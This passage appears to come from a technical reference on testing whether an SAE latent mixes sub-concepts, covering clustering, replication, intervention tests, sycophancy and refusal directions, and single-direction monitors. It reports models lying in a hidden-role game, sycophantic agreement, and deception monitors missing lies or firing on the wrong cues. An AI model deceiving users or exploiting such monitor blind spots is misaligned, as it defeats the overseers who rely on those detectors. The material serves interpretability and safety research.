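If firings are spread evenly around a circle, k-means cuts the circle into k equal arcs, whose positions change from one split to the next. A training boundary then falls at a random point within each test arc, leaving a share u of the arc on one side. The score is u² + (1 − u)², which averages 2/3 for every k above 1. The rule correctly finds no separate groups and returns k = 1. But it would also return k = 1 for a compact cloud with a single meaning, so the researcher still has to check for a manifold.

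Real text rarely covers a circle evenly. A latent for times of day might fire often on office hours and seldom on hours before dawn. Cluster boundaries tend to fall where there are few firings, so the clusters can replicate well even though the model represents time continuously. In a corpus with a different mix of hours, such as messages from night-shift workers, the boundaries should move.

### Groups that the score misses

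K-means can miss a rare sub-concept because splitting a common one in half reduces within-cluster variance more. If the main group is bell-shaped, the variance formulas given earlier imply that a sub-concept with 3% of the firings must be at least 4.6 standard deviations away for k-means to separate it at k = 2. If it is closer, it may appear only at a higher k, after k-means has cut the main group several times, and those unstable cuts lower the minimum.

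When the halves are small, a single misplaced firing can also lower the score sharply. With 100 firings in each half, a meaning that accounts for 3% of firings has about three members per half. If the training centroids misplace one of them, the cluster scores 1/3, and so does the whole clustering. In a cluster of 20, one misplaced member only lowers the score to 0.90. A reasonable minimum is therefore 20 members in each half. For a 3% meaning, that requires about 1,300 firings in total.

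Scoring each cluster separately can reveal stable clusters that a low minimum score would hide. *Rare Genomic Subtype Discovery from RNA-seq via Autoencoder Embeddings and Stability-Aware Clustering* (2025) clustered 146 kidney cancer samples. The silhouette score was highest at k = 2, which gave groups of 69 and 77 and no rare subtype. The study also measured how well each cluster persisted across repeated runs, found small but stable clusters at several values of k, and chose the simplest, k = 5. But searching many clusterings makes it more likely that a small cluster will look stable by chance, so any rare group found this way needs confirming on new documents.

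The score can also favour too few clusters. Akhanli and Hennig describe data with four clear clusters in two well-separated pairs, where a two-cluster solution may be more stable than the correct four. Choosing the k with the highest score would then give two. Choosing the largest k above the threshold gives four, provided the clusters within each pair are distinct enough to reach 0.8. For latent 52496, the split between food and browser data could easily score 0.97 at k = 2 while the further split into login and tracking cookies scored only 0.75 at k = 3, in which case the threshold rule would also choose two.

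The reason, as Tibshirani and Walther acknowledge, is that a clustering can wrongly separate firings that belong together or join firings that belong apart. Comparing two halves of the data reveals unstable separations, but it misses the error if both halves join the same two meanings, because the halves then agree.

Clustering with too small a k isn't reliably stable either. Von Luxburg places three round clusters at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7) and runs k-means with k = 2. When the clusters are equally common, k-means nearly always merges the upper two. When the upper right cluster makes up 60% of the data and the others 20% each, it sometimes merges the upper two and sometimes the left two. With equally common clusters, merging the upper pair adds 16.7 to the average squared distance to the cluster center, and merging the left pair adds 32.7. With the unequal clusters, the increases are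 closer, at 15 and 19.6, so k-means can more easily end with the worse merger. The relative frequency of the meanings can therefore change how stable a clustering is, even though k is wrong in both cases.

Mourer and colleagues propose that a good clustering should be stable and that none of its clusters should contain a stable division. Their score, Stadion, is the clustering's stability under added noise minus the average stability of the divisions found by clustering each cluster again. In the four-cluster example, this subtraction lowers the score for k = 2 because both of its clusters still split cleanly.

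The same idea works with prediction strength. After accepting a division into food and browser data, the researcher repeats the procedure on the browser firings alone and continues until no branch divides further. This gives a tree with a score at every fork. Tibshirani and Walther did something similar with gene activity from 85 breast cancer patients. The top division in their tree had a prediction strength of only 0.59, but the scores for individual pairs of the four proposed subtypes ranged from 0.59 to 0.92. Each further test adds a chance of a false positive, so the threshold against null data should become stricter as the number of tests grows.

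Akhanli and Hennig also object more generally that the best clustering depends on its purpose. Some uses, such as naming the meanings of "cookies", require gaps between groups. Others, such as a search tool that finds near-identical privacy notices, require the members of a group to be very similar even if there is no gap, and would need more clusters from the same firings. Stability can rule out clusterings that depend on the sample, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to use.

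### Subsampling and information criteria

Many stability methods use overlapping subsamples instead of separate halves. In 2002, Ben-Hur and colleagues drew 100 pairs of subsamples, clustered each subsample, and compared each pair's results on the points they shared. Two random subsamples that each contain 80% of the data share about 80% of their points, so some of their agreement comes from shared data. Tibshirani and Walther add that when k is one too high, only one true cluster splits. With ten true clusters, the other nine still match and the similarity stays near 0.9, which is why prediction strength uses the worst cluster instead of the average.

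Li and colleagues compare the clustering of each subsample with the clustering of the full data. For each point, they add the share of its cluster-mates that stay with it to the share of other points that stay apart from it, then subtract 1. They drop the least stable 5% of points before averaging these scores, which protects the result from scattered firings but could also remove a rare meaning. When two values of k tie, they choose the larger.

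Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani (2026), in *ERICA*, repeatedly cluster a large random part of the data, assign the remaining points to the clusters, and count how often each point lands in each cluster. A firing that joins the browser group in 48 of its 50 held-out trials scores 0.96, and one that joins it in 27 scores 0.54. Low scores make it easy to find ambiguous firings, such as one on a page that opens with "Cookies". On three breast cancer data sets, the method found clusterings that did not replicate, in contrast to earlier studies. Sorooshyari and colleagues stress that replication is necessary but not sufficient. They cite simulations by Dangl and Leisch in which separate halves gave more reliable estimates of k than bootstrapping or overlapping subsets.

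Information criteria avoid resampling altogether. The researcher fits a mixture of k Gaussians to all the firings and chooses the k with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = -2 \log L + m \log n$$

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture, m is the number of parameters, and n is the number of firings. This approach can return k = 1, and it handles elongated groups better than k-means because each Gaussian can have its own shape.

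The number of groups BIC selects depends heavily on how freely the Gaussians can vary in shape. In 30 dimensions, an extra Gaussian with its own covariance matrix adds 496 parameters. With 1,000 firings, log L has to rise by about 1,700 to justify them. Modeling two equally common groups four standard deviations apart as two Gaussians raises it by only about 170, so BIC would select one. If all the Gaussians share one covariance matrix, an extra one adds 31 parameters and needs a rise of only 107, so BIC selects two.

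Li and colleagues warn that the Gaussian assumption makes such methods vulnerable to outliers and non-Gaussian shapes. Two Gaussians fit a single skewed group better than one, and the improvement in fit grows in proportion to n, while BIC's penalty grows only with log n. With enough firings, BIC will divide almost any group that isn't exactly Gaussian. It is therefore more useful as a secondary check on a moderate sample than as the main rule. Elongation or skew is the first thing to check if BIC disagrees with prediction strength.

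### Replication in another corpus

Random halves of one corpus share its sources, formats and conventions, so a grouping by website layout can replicate between them. The second corpus should therefore come from a different source. If the first is made up of web pages, the second might be books, forum posts or transcripts, provided the latent fires on enough of them.

Prompted by cancer studies from different hospitals, Masoero, Thomas and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this in *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis*. They cluster each data set, assign the second set's points to the first set's clusters, and compare that grouping with the second set's own clusters. Their main score is the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of points on which two groupings agree and rescales the result so that 1 is perfect agreement and random groupings average 0. They estimate the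 score's uncertainty by resampling both data sets with replacement and repeating the procedure. For latents, resampling whole documents is better than resampling single firings.

The two scores have different scales. The division in the worked example has a prediction strength of 0.90 but an adjusted Rand index of 0.81, so a threshold chosen for one doesn't carry over to the other.

A low score in the second corpus can just mean that one of the meanings is missing there. Masoero and colleagues simulated two data sets of three clusters each, with two clusters in common. The cluster that existed only in the first data set scored about 0. One of the shared clusters also scored badly, because the centroids from the first data set merged it with a neighboring cluster that existed only in the second. If the second corpus were a set of cookbooks, k-means with k = 2 would still divide the recipes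 into two groups, and the result would look like a failure to replicate.

The researcher should first count how many new firings fall nearest to each old centroid and read some from each group. If one group is nearly empty, the new corpus has too few examples to test that sub-concept. The score also depends on which corpus supplies the centroids, since centroids from a varied corpus may work well on a narrow one even when centroids from the narrow corpus fail on the varied one. The main test should use the centroids from the first corpus, because the proposed labels are based on them.

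### Replication in other SAEs

All of this starts from a latent in one SAE, but another SAE trained on the same model might not contain it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most reappeared in either nearly all or almost none. Those that rarely reappeared fired less often and had little effect on the model's predictions. Their labels were also more likely to describe pieces of words than phrases or meanings.

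The stability of SAE latents across seeds varies a lot with how the SAEs are trained. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of latents had a match in both other SAEs. The share was 56% with 128 active latents and only 3% with 256, where most latents had stopped firing. The three runs used the same data order, which probably made matches easier to find.

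Lim and colleagues also found that the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 on the same tokens, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. A researcher can therefore find the counterpart of latent 52496 by decoder similarity and confirm it by correlating activations.

If both latents fire on the same tokens and the researcher clusters the model's own activations, clustering the counterpart's firings uses almost the same vectors as the first analysis, so the two will agree whether or not the groups are real. Using different documents avoids this, but it then repeats the earlier test on new text. A second seed is more useful for showing whether the mixture recurs. If the counterpart fires on 95% of the baking contexts but only 20% of the browser ones, both meanings may still be real concepts in the model, but their sharing a latent would be a peculiarity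 of the first SAE.

Lacking a counterpart is not a good reason to discard a latent or its sub-concepts. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a filter for seed stability on latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The filter would have removed four latents for zinc-binding sites and one for a particular amino acid in a known motif, although protein data supported the interpretations of all five. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents often lie in a subspace that other seeds reproduce with different directions. That doesn't seem to explain the instability of these five, whose subspaces were even less stable than those of ordinary amino-acid latents.

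### Sorting new examples by label

Finally, the labels have to describe the clusters well enough for someone else to use them. To check this, a person or a language model sorts new firings, shown in context, by the proposed labels without seeing the clusters or activations. The options should include "both" and "neither". The researcher then compares each answer with the cluster whose centroid is nearest to that firing.

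The sample should contain equal numbers of examples from each cluster. If 90% of the sampled firings concern food, a judge who always answers "food" is right 90% of the time. With 50 examples from each of two clusters, guessing gives 50%, and a judge who gets 90 of the 100 right has a true accuracy of roughly 83 to 94%. Reporting accuracy separately for each cluster also helps, since a precise label for one can raise the overall accuracy enough to obscure a vague label for the other.

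The check needs a control, because language models can write plausible labels for almost any set of texts. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* used random sentences and reassigned descriptions as controls. For this check, the researcher can divide the same firings at random, have the same model label the two groups, and ask the judge to sort new firings with those labels. Accuracy should stay near 50%. If it doesn't, something in the examples reveals the correct group.

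Judges may also rely on surface features. In the Boltz-1 study, the judge had to spot an example that didn't belong, and it responded largely to which amino acid was present. A judge sorting "cookies" contexts might similarly rely on capital letters or numbered lists. Showing the text in lower case and without its layout removes the easiest clues.

High accuracy is evidence for the labels but not for the number of clusters. If a latent fires on times from early morning to noon, a judge can sort its firings almost perfectly into "before nine" and "nine or later", and just as well into four or five shorter periods.

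## Testing whether the model uses the sub-concepts differently

Later layers of Gemma might respond to latent 52496 in the same way in both groups of "cookies" firings, even if the groups replicate in every corpus and a judge sorts new examples into them without a mistake. Clustering, replication and label checks only observe the model as it runs, so to test whether the model uses a difference, a researcher has to change its activations and see how the output changes.

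### What observation can't settle

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is zero on every text in the corpus. Then a model that outputs h₁ and one that outputs h₁ + 5h₂ behave identically on the corpus. Adding 1 to h₂ leaves the first model's output unchanged but raises the second's by 5, and we could not have predicted which would happen by clustering or probing that corpus.

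Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. They study the average first-order effect of making a change Δ(H) to an activation H:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here F(H) is an output such as the log-probability of an answer, and the gradient ∇F(H) gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. If the average change points partly outside the directions in which the observed activations differ from one another, the data are compatible with any value of α, positive or negative, without further assumptions about F. This is usually the case. The sets of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so the activations in a set can differ from one another in at most ten dimensions out of thousands.

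In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that ranks latents by observational evidence put latent 102779 first, but removing it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing latent 99439, which ranked 23rd, raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although this removal was only a quarter as large as the first. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the results, but the pattern held across four pairs of models and SAEs. Among single-latent removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases and a linear probe in 17 to 35%. The probe could score below 50% because it read only the final token, so it predicted no change for latents that fired only on earlier tokens.

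Groups of firings are observational evidence too, so they can replicate without affecting what the model does next.

### The intervention test

The test needs a direction for each sub-concept and an output that should change if the model uses it. For a browser-cookie direction, the output might be the probability of words such as "consent" and "tracking". The procedure is then:

1. Estimate the directions from the exploration documents.
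2. Choose the outputs before intervening.
3. Add or remove each direction on held-out inputs, at several strengths, and record the change in every output.
4. Repeat this with random directions of the same length and with a direction for an unrelated concept.

If the sub-concepts work separately, each direction should change its own output much more than the others. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, express this as a selectivity ratio:

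$$s = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{\max\big(1,\; |\Delta_{\text{side}}|\big)}$$

Both changes are in percentage points, and Δ_side is the largest change in any other output. A 12-point change in the target with a 2-point side effect gives s = 6. The minimum of 1 in the denominator keeps tiny side effects from inflating s, so the same 12-point change with a 0.1-point side effect gives s = 12 instead of 120. They count a layer as selective if the target changes by at least 3 points and s is at least 3.

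Random directions show how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the model. They need to be the same length as the real direction, because a longer vector usually changes the output more, whatever it represents. Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether parts of their SAE affected Mistral 7B's use of month and weekday names. For months, they compared vectors from the month group with vectors from the weekday group and with random ones, all of the same length. The weekday vectors are a stricter control than the random ones, because the model may hardly use a random direction.

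When the intervention removes latents, the controls should be other latents that fire about as often and as strongly. In one experiment by Hoang and colleagues, removing nine chosen latents cut Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task that required looking up a label given earlier in the prompt. Removing nine matched latents left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

The outputs also need room to increase or decrease. If the model already agrees with every true statement, a direction that increases agreement in general will appear to have no side effect on true statements.

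These tests assume that the direction exists, which is worth checking first. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, a difference-in-means direction separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.81. But the activations had 1,536 dimensions, enough to separate almost any labelling of 52 examples. The AUROC fell to 0.53 on questions the direction hadn't been fitted to.

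With more data, the best cross-validated scores were 0.58 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B, while shuffled labels gave thresholds of about 0.57 and 0.58. Aamir and Bin Adil did not intervene because they had decided in advance to require a score of 0.70. The same procedure detected whether the user had objected at all with an AUROC of 1.000. This control is easy because an objection changes the prompt's length and format, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a subtle direction.

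### From supervised directions to a single latent

The most developed examples of this test concern sycophancy and refusal. They use supervised directions, which researchers estimate from labelled examples, rather than groups first found inside one latent. Researchers can apply the same design and controls to SAE latents, but not the conclusions about how many concepts there are.

The main difference is that a supervised study has a direction for each sub-concept, whereas a latent has one decoder direction for all of them. A researcher can still remove latent 52496 in recipes, then in privacy notices, and compare how the output changes. If removing it makes "dough" less likely in recipes and "consent" less likely in privacy notices, later layers are using the same vector differently.

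A difference in effects between the two groups of text isn't enough to establish two concepts, because a latent's effects can vary with the context even when its concept stays the same. Hoang and colleagues selected 239 latents that were active on nearly all prompts for a task such as copying a word or applying a rule, and only three of them had effects along one consistent direction. The comparison therefore needs other latents that fire in both kinds of text and have one clear meaning. If latent 52496 represents two concepts, its effects should differ more between the groups than the effects of these other latents do.

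A researcher can also test the difference between the groups directly. They subtract the average activation for food firings from the average for browser firings, remove the latent's own direction from the result, and add what remains to activations in recipes. If the predictions after "cookies" shift towards browser words, the model uses that difference. But because the added vector excludes the latent's direction, this would show only that Gemma distinguishes the two senses, possibly through other latents. Removing latent 52496 in each group is the better test of the latent itself.

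### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked whether it is a single behaviour inside the model. They distinguished three behaviours: accepting a false claim (sycophantic agreement), accepting a true one (genuine agreement), and excessive praise. Their prompts stated claims about arithmetic and simple facts, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5". They kept only questions the model answered correctly when the prompt didn't suggest an answer. They used responses with and without praise so that praise and agreement varied independently.

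Each behaviour had its own difference-in-means direction, computed at every layer of Qwen3-30B. The directions for true and false agreement were nearly identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and their cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. From layer 30 they moved partly back together. The praise direction stayed close to perpendicular to both at every layer, with cosines below 0.2. The early layers thus seem to represent agreement in general, while the middle layers seem to separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. On this reading, there would be two concepts in layer 5 (agreement and praise) and three in layer 25 (true agreement, false agreement and praise).

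Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to the model's activations and measured all three behaviours. The table gives averages over all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in target | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | True agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
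| | True agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The results for praise are convincing, but those for the two kinds of agreement are harder to interpret because the unsteered model already accepted nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered towards false agreement and away from true agreement. A single direction for general agreement would have given the same results. Adding it would make the model accept false claims while its agreement with true ones stayed at the maximum, and subtracting it would make the model reject true claims while its agreement with false ones stayed near zero.

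The other evidence for separate kinds of agreement doesn't have this problem. Removing the false-agreement directions from the activations reduced the AUROC for detecting false agreement to about chance, but removing the true-agreement directions in later layers did not. The researchers also steered the model on harder questions about common misconceptions, where it accepted the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers before steering. The selectivity ratio was 4.5 for the false-agreement direction and 2.9 for the true-agreement direction.

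A test with longer conversations gave a mixed result. Users pressed a false belief over several turns, and steering towards false agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for true agreement. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. The two kinds of agreement are probably separable in this model, though less cleanly than they appear in the table.

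*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports contrary evidence. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of 25 topics, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, or "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Agreeing with both sides of a question of taste indicates sycophancy, while a user would want the model to keep agreeing with the correct side of a factual question. The steering direction was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement.

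This direction lowered both kinds of agreement. Sycophantic agreement started at 93% and fell by 89%, while agreement with correct facts started at 96% and fell by 14%. Random directions produced a gap of only 7 points between the two, so the large difference is specific to this direction. The drop in agreement with correct facts also depended on the prompt. When Buchan removed an instruction to answer like a friend in a casual conversation and steered at half the strength, that agreement fell from 100% to 70%.

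Buchan also found that activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, even though the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable from activations without being "writable". But the subspaces could differ because the topics did. The sycophantic items were mostly about things like tea and coffee, and the factual ones were about things like vaccines and the moon landing.

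The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Buchan's direction pools every kind of agreement, so it was unlikely to affect only one kind. It also comes from layer 8, while Vennemeyer and colleagues found that true and false agreement separate only after the early layers. Buchan's result therefore doesn't rule out steering true and false agreement separately, but it does show that a direction can look like a "sycophancy direction" if nobody tests it on true statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues add that a direction estimated from mixed examples will overlap with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so successful steering with one vector is poor evidence that the vector represents a single concept.

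The number of sub-concepts can also differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. It uses the idea of double dissociation from cognitive science, where the best evidence that two abilities are separate is that each can fail without the other. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each vector worked about equally well on both kinds. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by 19.

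In Llama, Baez and colleagues reached lower rates of sycophancy with two separate vectors than with a combined one. Their lowest rates with the combined vector were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy, compared with 9% and 7% with two vectors. Some of this improvement may come from having two strengths to adjust, since trying more settings gives more chances of a low result.

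The result may also depend on where researchers intervene. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) steered individual attention heads in Gemma-3 instead of the residual stream. Steering with a truthfulness direction improved accuracy but did little to stop the model from changing its answer under pressure, while a sycophancy direction reduced those changes with little effect on accuracy. Buchan suggests that a distinction may be clear in a few heads but diluted once their outputs are added together. If so, failing to separate two sub-concepts in the residual stream wouldn't show that the model has only one.

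### Refusal

Chat models refuse requests for many reasons, including potential harm, missing information and abilities the model lacks. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The categories included hate speech, professional advice, unanswerable questions and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

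In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions formed two broad clusters, one for safety and content policy and another for missing abilities or information. A cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence by itself that two directions differ, because each direction came from only 32 prompts of each type and sampling error lowers cosines. It should be compared with the cosine between two estimates of the direction for the same category.

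Steering with the 11 directions changed refusal rates in almost the same way. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unsteered model refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, steering with any of the directions raised refusals to 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of the harmless ones. Rates this high could hide differences between the directions, but weaker steering showed much the same trade-off. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen-7B, which left both rates near 50%. The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals. Some made the model cite danger or illegality, and others made it say that it isn't human or that it didn't understand.

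Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals in the safety categories, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Removing a direction estimated from all 11 categories together affected refusals much more broadly. The categories therefore seem to share a component, with some also depending on something else.

A simple model shows how one structure can produce all three results. Suppose the direction for category i combines a shared part s with a part t_i of its own, where all these parts are perpendicular and have length one:

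$$v_i = \frac{s + t_i}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \langle v_i, v_j\rangle = \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{for } i \ne j$$

The directions have cosines of 0.5, so they look distinct. But adding any of them moves the activation by the same amount along s, and if the decision to refuse depends on s, they will all steer alike. Now take an activation s + t_j from category j. Removing its own direction v_j leaves nothing, while removing the direction of another category leaves

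$$(s + t_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}(s + t_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}s + t_j - \tfrac{1}{2}t_i$$

which still contains half of the shared part and all of t_j. Refusals in category j may then survive. The real geometry is less regular, but 11 distinct directions, one steering effect and incomplete removal don't contradict one another.

The SAE analysis by Joad and colleagues supports this account. A small core of latents was active across many categories of refusal, and a longer tail was specific to one or a few. Steering with random latents had much weaker effects. Several core latents received labels about harm when the examples came from one dataset and labels about the model's limits when they came from another. These latents would be good candidates for the tests in this reference, since the two labels could reflect separate meanings, a general concept of refusal, or just the examples that the labelling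 model saw.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They describe these regions as cones:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The b_i are perpendicular directions of length one, and any combination of them with non-negative weights should affect refusal. Every model tested had such cones with up to five dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in the cones became less effective, but the decline was smaller in larger models.

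Finding five dimensions does not mean the model has five concepts, because the optimisation procedure searched for directions that produced the same behaviour. The number of dimensions measures how many ways there are to change refusal, not how many reasons for refusing the model distinguishes. But different directions in one cone worked best on different prompts, so they are not just copies of one another.

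The same study shows why a cosine of zero isn't enough to establish independence. Two perpendicular directions don't interfere at the layer where someone removes one of them, but later layers can mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how far later activations pointed along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer l,

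$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda\big)$$

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. They found several refusal directions that approximately satisfied this, although the later ones in the search had weaker effects. They trained the directions to meet the condition on harmful requests at the last token, so the independence may not extend to other inputs or positions.

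*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports more selective effects for two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. One direction distinguished harmful requests from ordinary questions, and the other did the same for questions about the model's own instructions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Disabling SAE latents associated with the harm direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left the rate for questions about the model's instructions at 100%. Disabling latents associated with the other direction lowered the refusal rate for questions about the model's instructions from 100% to 35%, while the rate for harmful requests was 95%. Disabling random latents had no such effect.

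These are the results one would expect from two separate mechanisms, but there were only about 20 test prompts of each type. The evidence is also weaker on a second measure, a judge model's rating of how far each response complied, from 0 to 5. The score for harmful requests rose by 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 1.50. The score for questions about the model's instructions rose by only 0.20, and its interval included zero. The model had mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers. Selectivity also depended on the layer. In a late layer, disabling the harm latents raised the score by 0.75 for harmful requests and by 0.65 for questions about the model's instructions.

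Khindkar and Povarova also added the harm direction while the model was answering questions about its instructions. The model still refused most of them, but words and phrases associated with harmful content rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. Part of the increase comes from stock phrases on the word list, such as "I cannot provide". The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. These results fit the finding by Joad and colleagues that refusal directions differ mainly in how the model refuses. A test that recorded only whether the model refused would have found almost no difference.

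### Choosing the count for the purpose

Someone who wants to know how many concepts of refusal a model has would get a different number from each method.

| Method | Result for refusal | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing directions | 11 distinct directions in two clusters | Describing or detecting the categories |
| Steering | Roughly one effect on whether the model refuses | Making a behaviour more or less common |
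| Ablation | A shared part and at least one other | Predicting what survives when a direction is removed |
| Searching for cones | Up to five dimensions | Finding how many ways there are to change the behaviour |

A latent's label should be based first on the groups of inputs and whether they replicate, and its description should include the intervention results. If removing latent 52496 had the same effect in recipes and privacy notices, the single label "the word cookies, in either sense" would be enough unless a user had to tell the senses apart.

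A researcher who plans to change the model's behaviour should use side effects to decide how many directions are needed. One direction is enough if it changes the target behaviour and nothing else that matters, even if its examples form several groups. If it also reduces agreement with true statements, the researcher should try separate directions. To claim that two sub-concepts have separate mechanisms, the researcher needs to show that changing each one selectively affects its own outputs, using outputs that have room to rise and fall. If no difference appears, the result applies only to the outputs, layers and intervention strengths tested.

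A direction that steers every subtype may not detect every subtype, because monitors only read activations. In Llama, the factual sycophancy vector of Baez and colleagues shifted opinion sycophancy by 19 points. But a probe trained on factual sycophancy had an AUC of only 0.61 on opinions, compared with 0.91 on new factual examples.

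## What monitors built on one direction miss

A monitor is a detector that runs on a deployed model and flags inputs, outputs or internal states. The kind that takes the least compute measures how far each activation extends along one direction, which may come from a probe or an SAE latent, and flags any that exceed a threshold. The factual-sycophancy probe scored only 0.61 on opinions, so it would make a poor monitor for sycophancy in general, but testing it only on factual questions wouldn't reveal this.

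If the direction is too broad, a monitor built on it flags harmless text that resembles the target, as when a deception monitor flags a short story. The monitor misses some kinds of the target if the direction is too narrow. The same direction can have both faults, so fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other.

A direction can be too narrow without anyone noticing, as a latent for "living room" shows. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers could tell if a sentence contained that phrase. Latent 122774 of a Gemma 2 9B SAE had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. If a latent never fired on sentences without the phrase, an AUC of 0.64 would mean it fired on only 28% of the sentences with it. When the researchers had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly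 on the English version and not at all on the French one. As with feature absorption, clustering the latent's firings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the missing cases aren't among them.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether their SAE classifier had failed on French because some of its eight latents were irrelevant. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by just 0.024, far less than the AUC had fallen between languages. On eight tasks where the test distribution differed from the training distribution, classifiers built on latents often did worse than logistic regression on the model's activations.

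### Single latents as safety detectors

Harmful intent is harder to detect than a phrase. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether one latent could detect it in Gemma 2 9B. Their training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply. The researchers also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for instance by asking only for the text's word count. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and ways of making prompts innocuous.

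A linear probe on the model's activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the final test. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half the gap. Combinations of about 20 latents fitted the training data but still did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. The model may not have a single concept of harmful intent, or the SAE may have failed to learn it. The SAE certainly lost some relevant information, since probes trained on its reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the final test than probes trained on the original activations. The comparison also slightly favours the linear probe, because they had used SAE latents to find and remove misleading cues from the data. In an early version of the data, only the harmless examples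 contained questions, so a latent for question marks was one of the best detectors of harmful intent.

Latents whose labels mention deception did no better in *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 38 models played a game with hidden roles in which lying was the easiest way to win, and all of them lied at least once. Gemma Scope latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies examined. Only a latent for secrecy activated reliably, and it might well activate for honest players too, since the game is about secret roles.

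These results are preliminary because the samples were small, but they point to a likely problem with choosing which latent to monitor by its label. A latent that fires on news reports about misinformation may represent deception as a topic. A model can lie without mentioning that topic, so a monitor built on this latent could miss the lie.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success separating groups of responses by their overall latent activity. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared refusals with responses that made the trade. But the latents that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". A monitor built on them would probably flag lawful trades as well.

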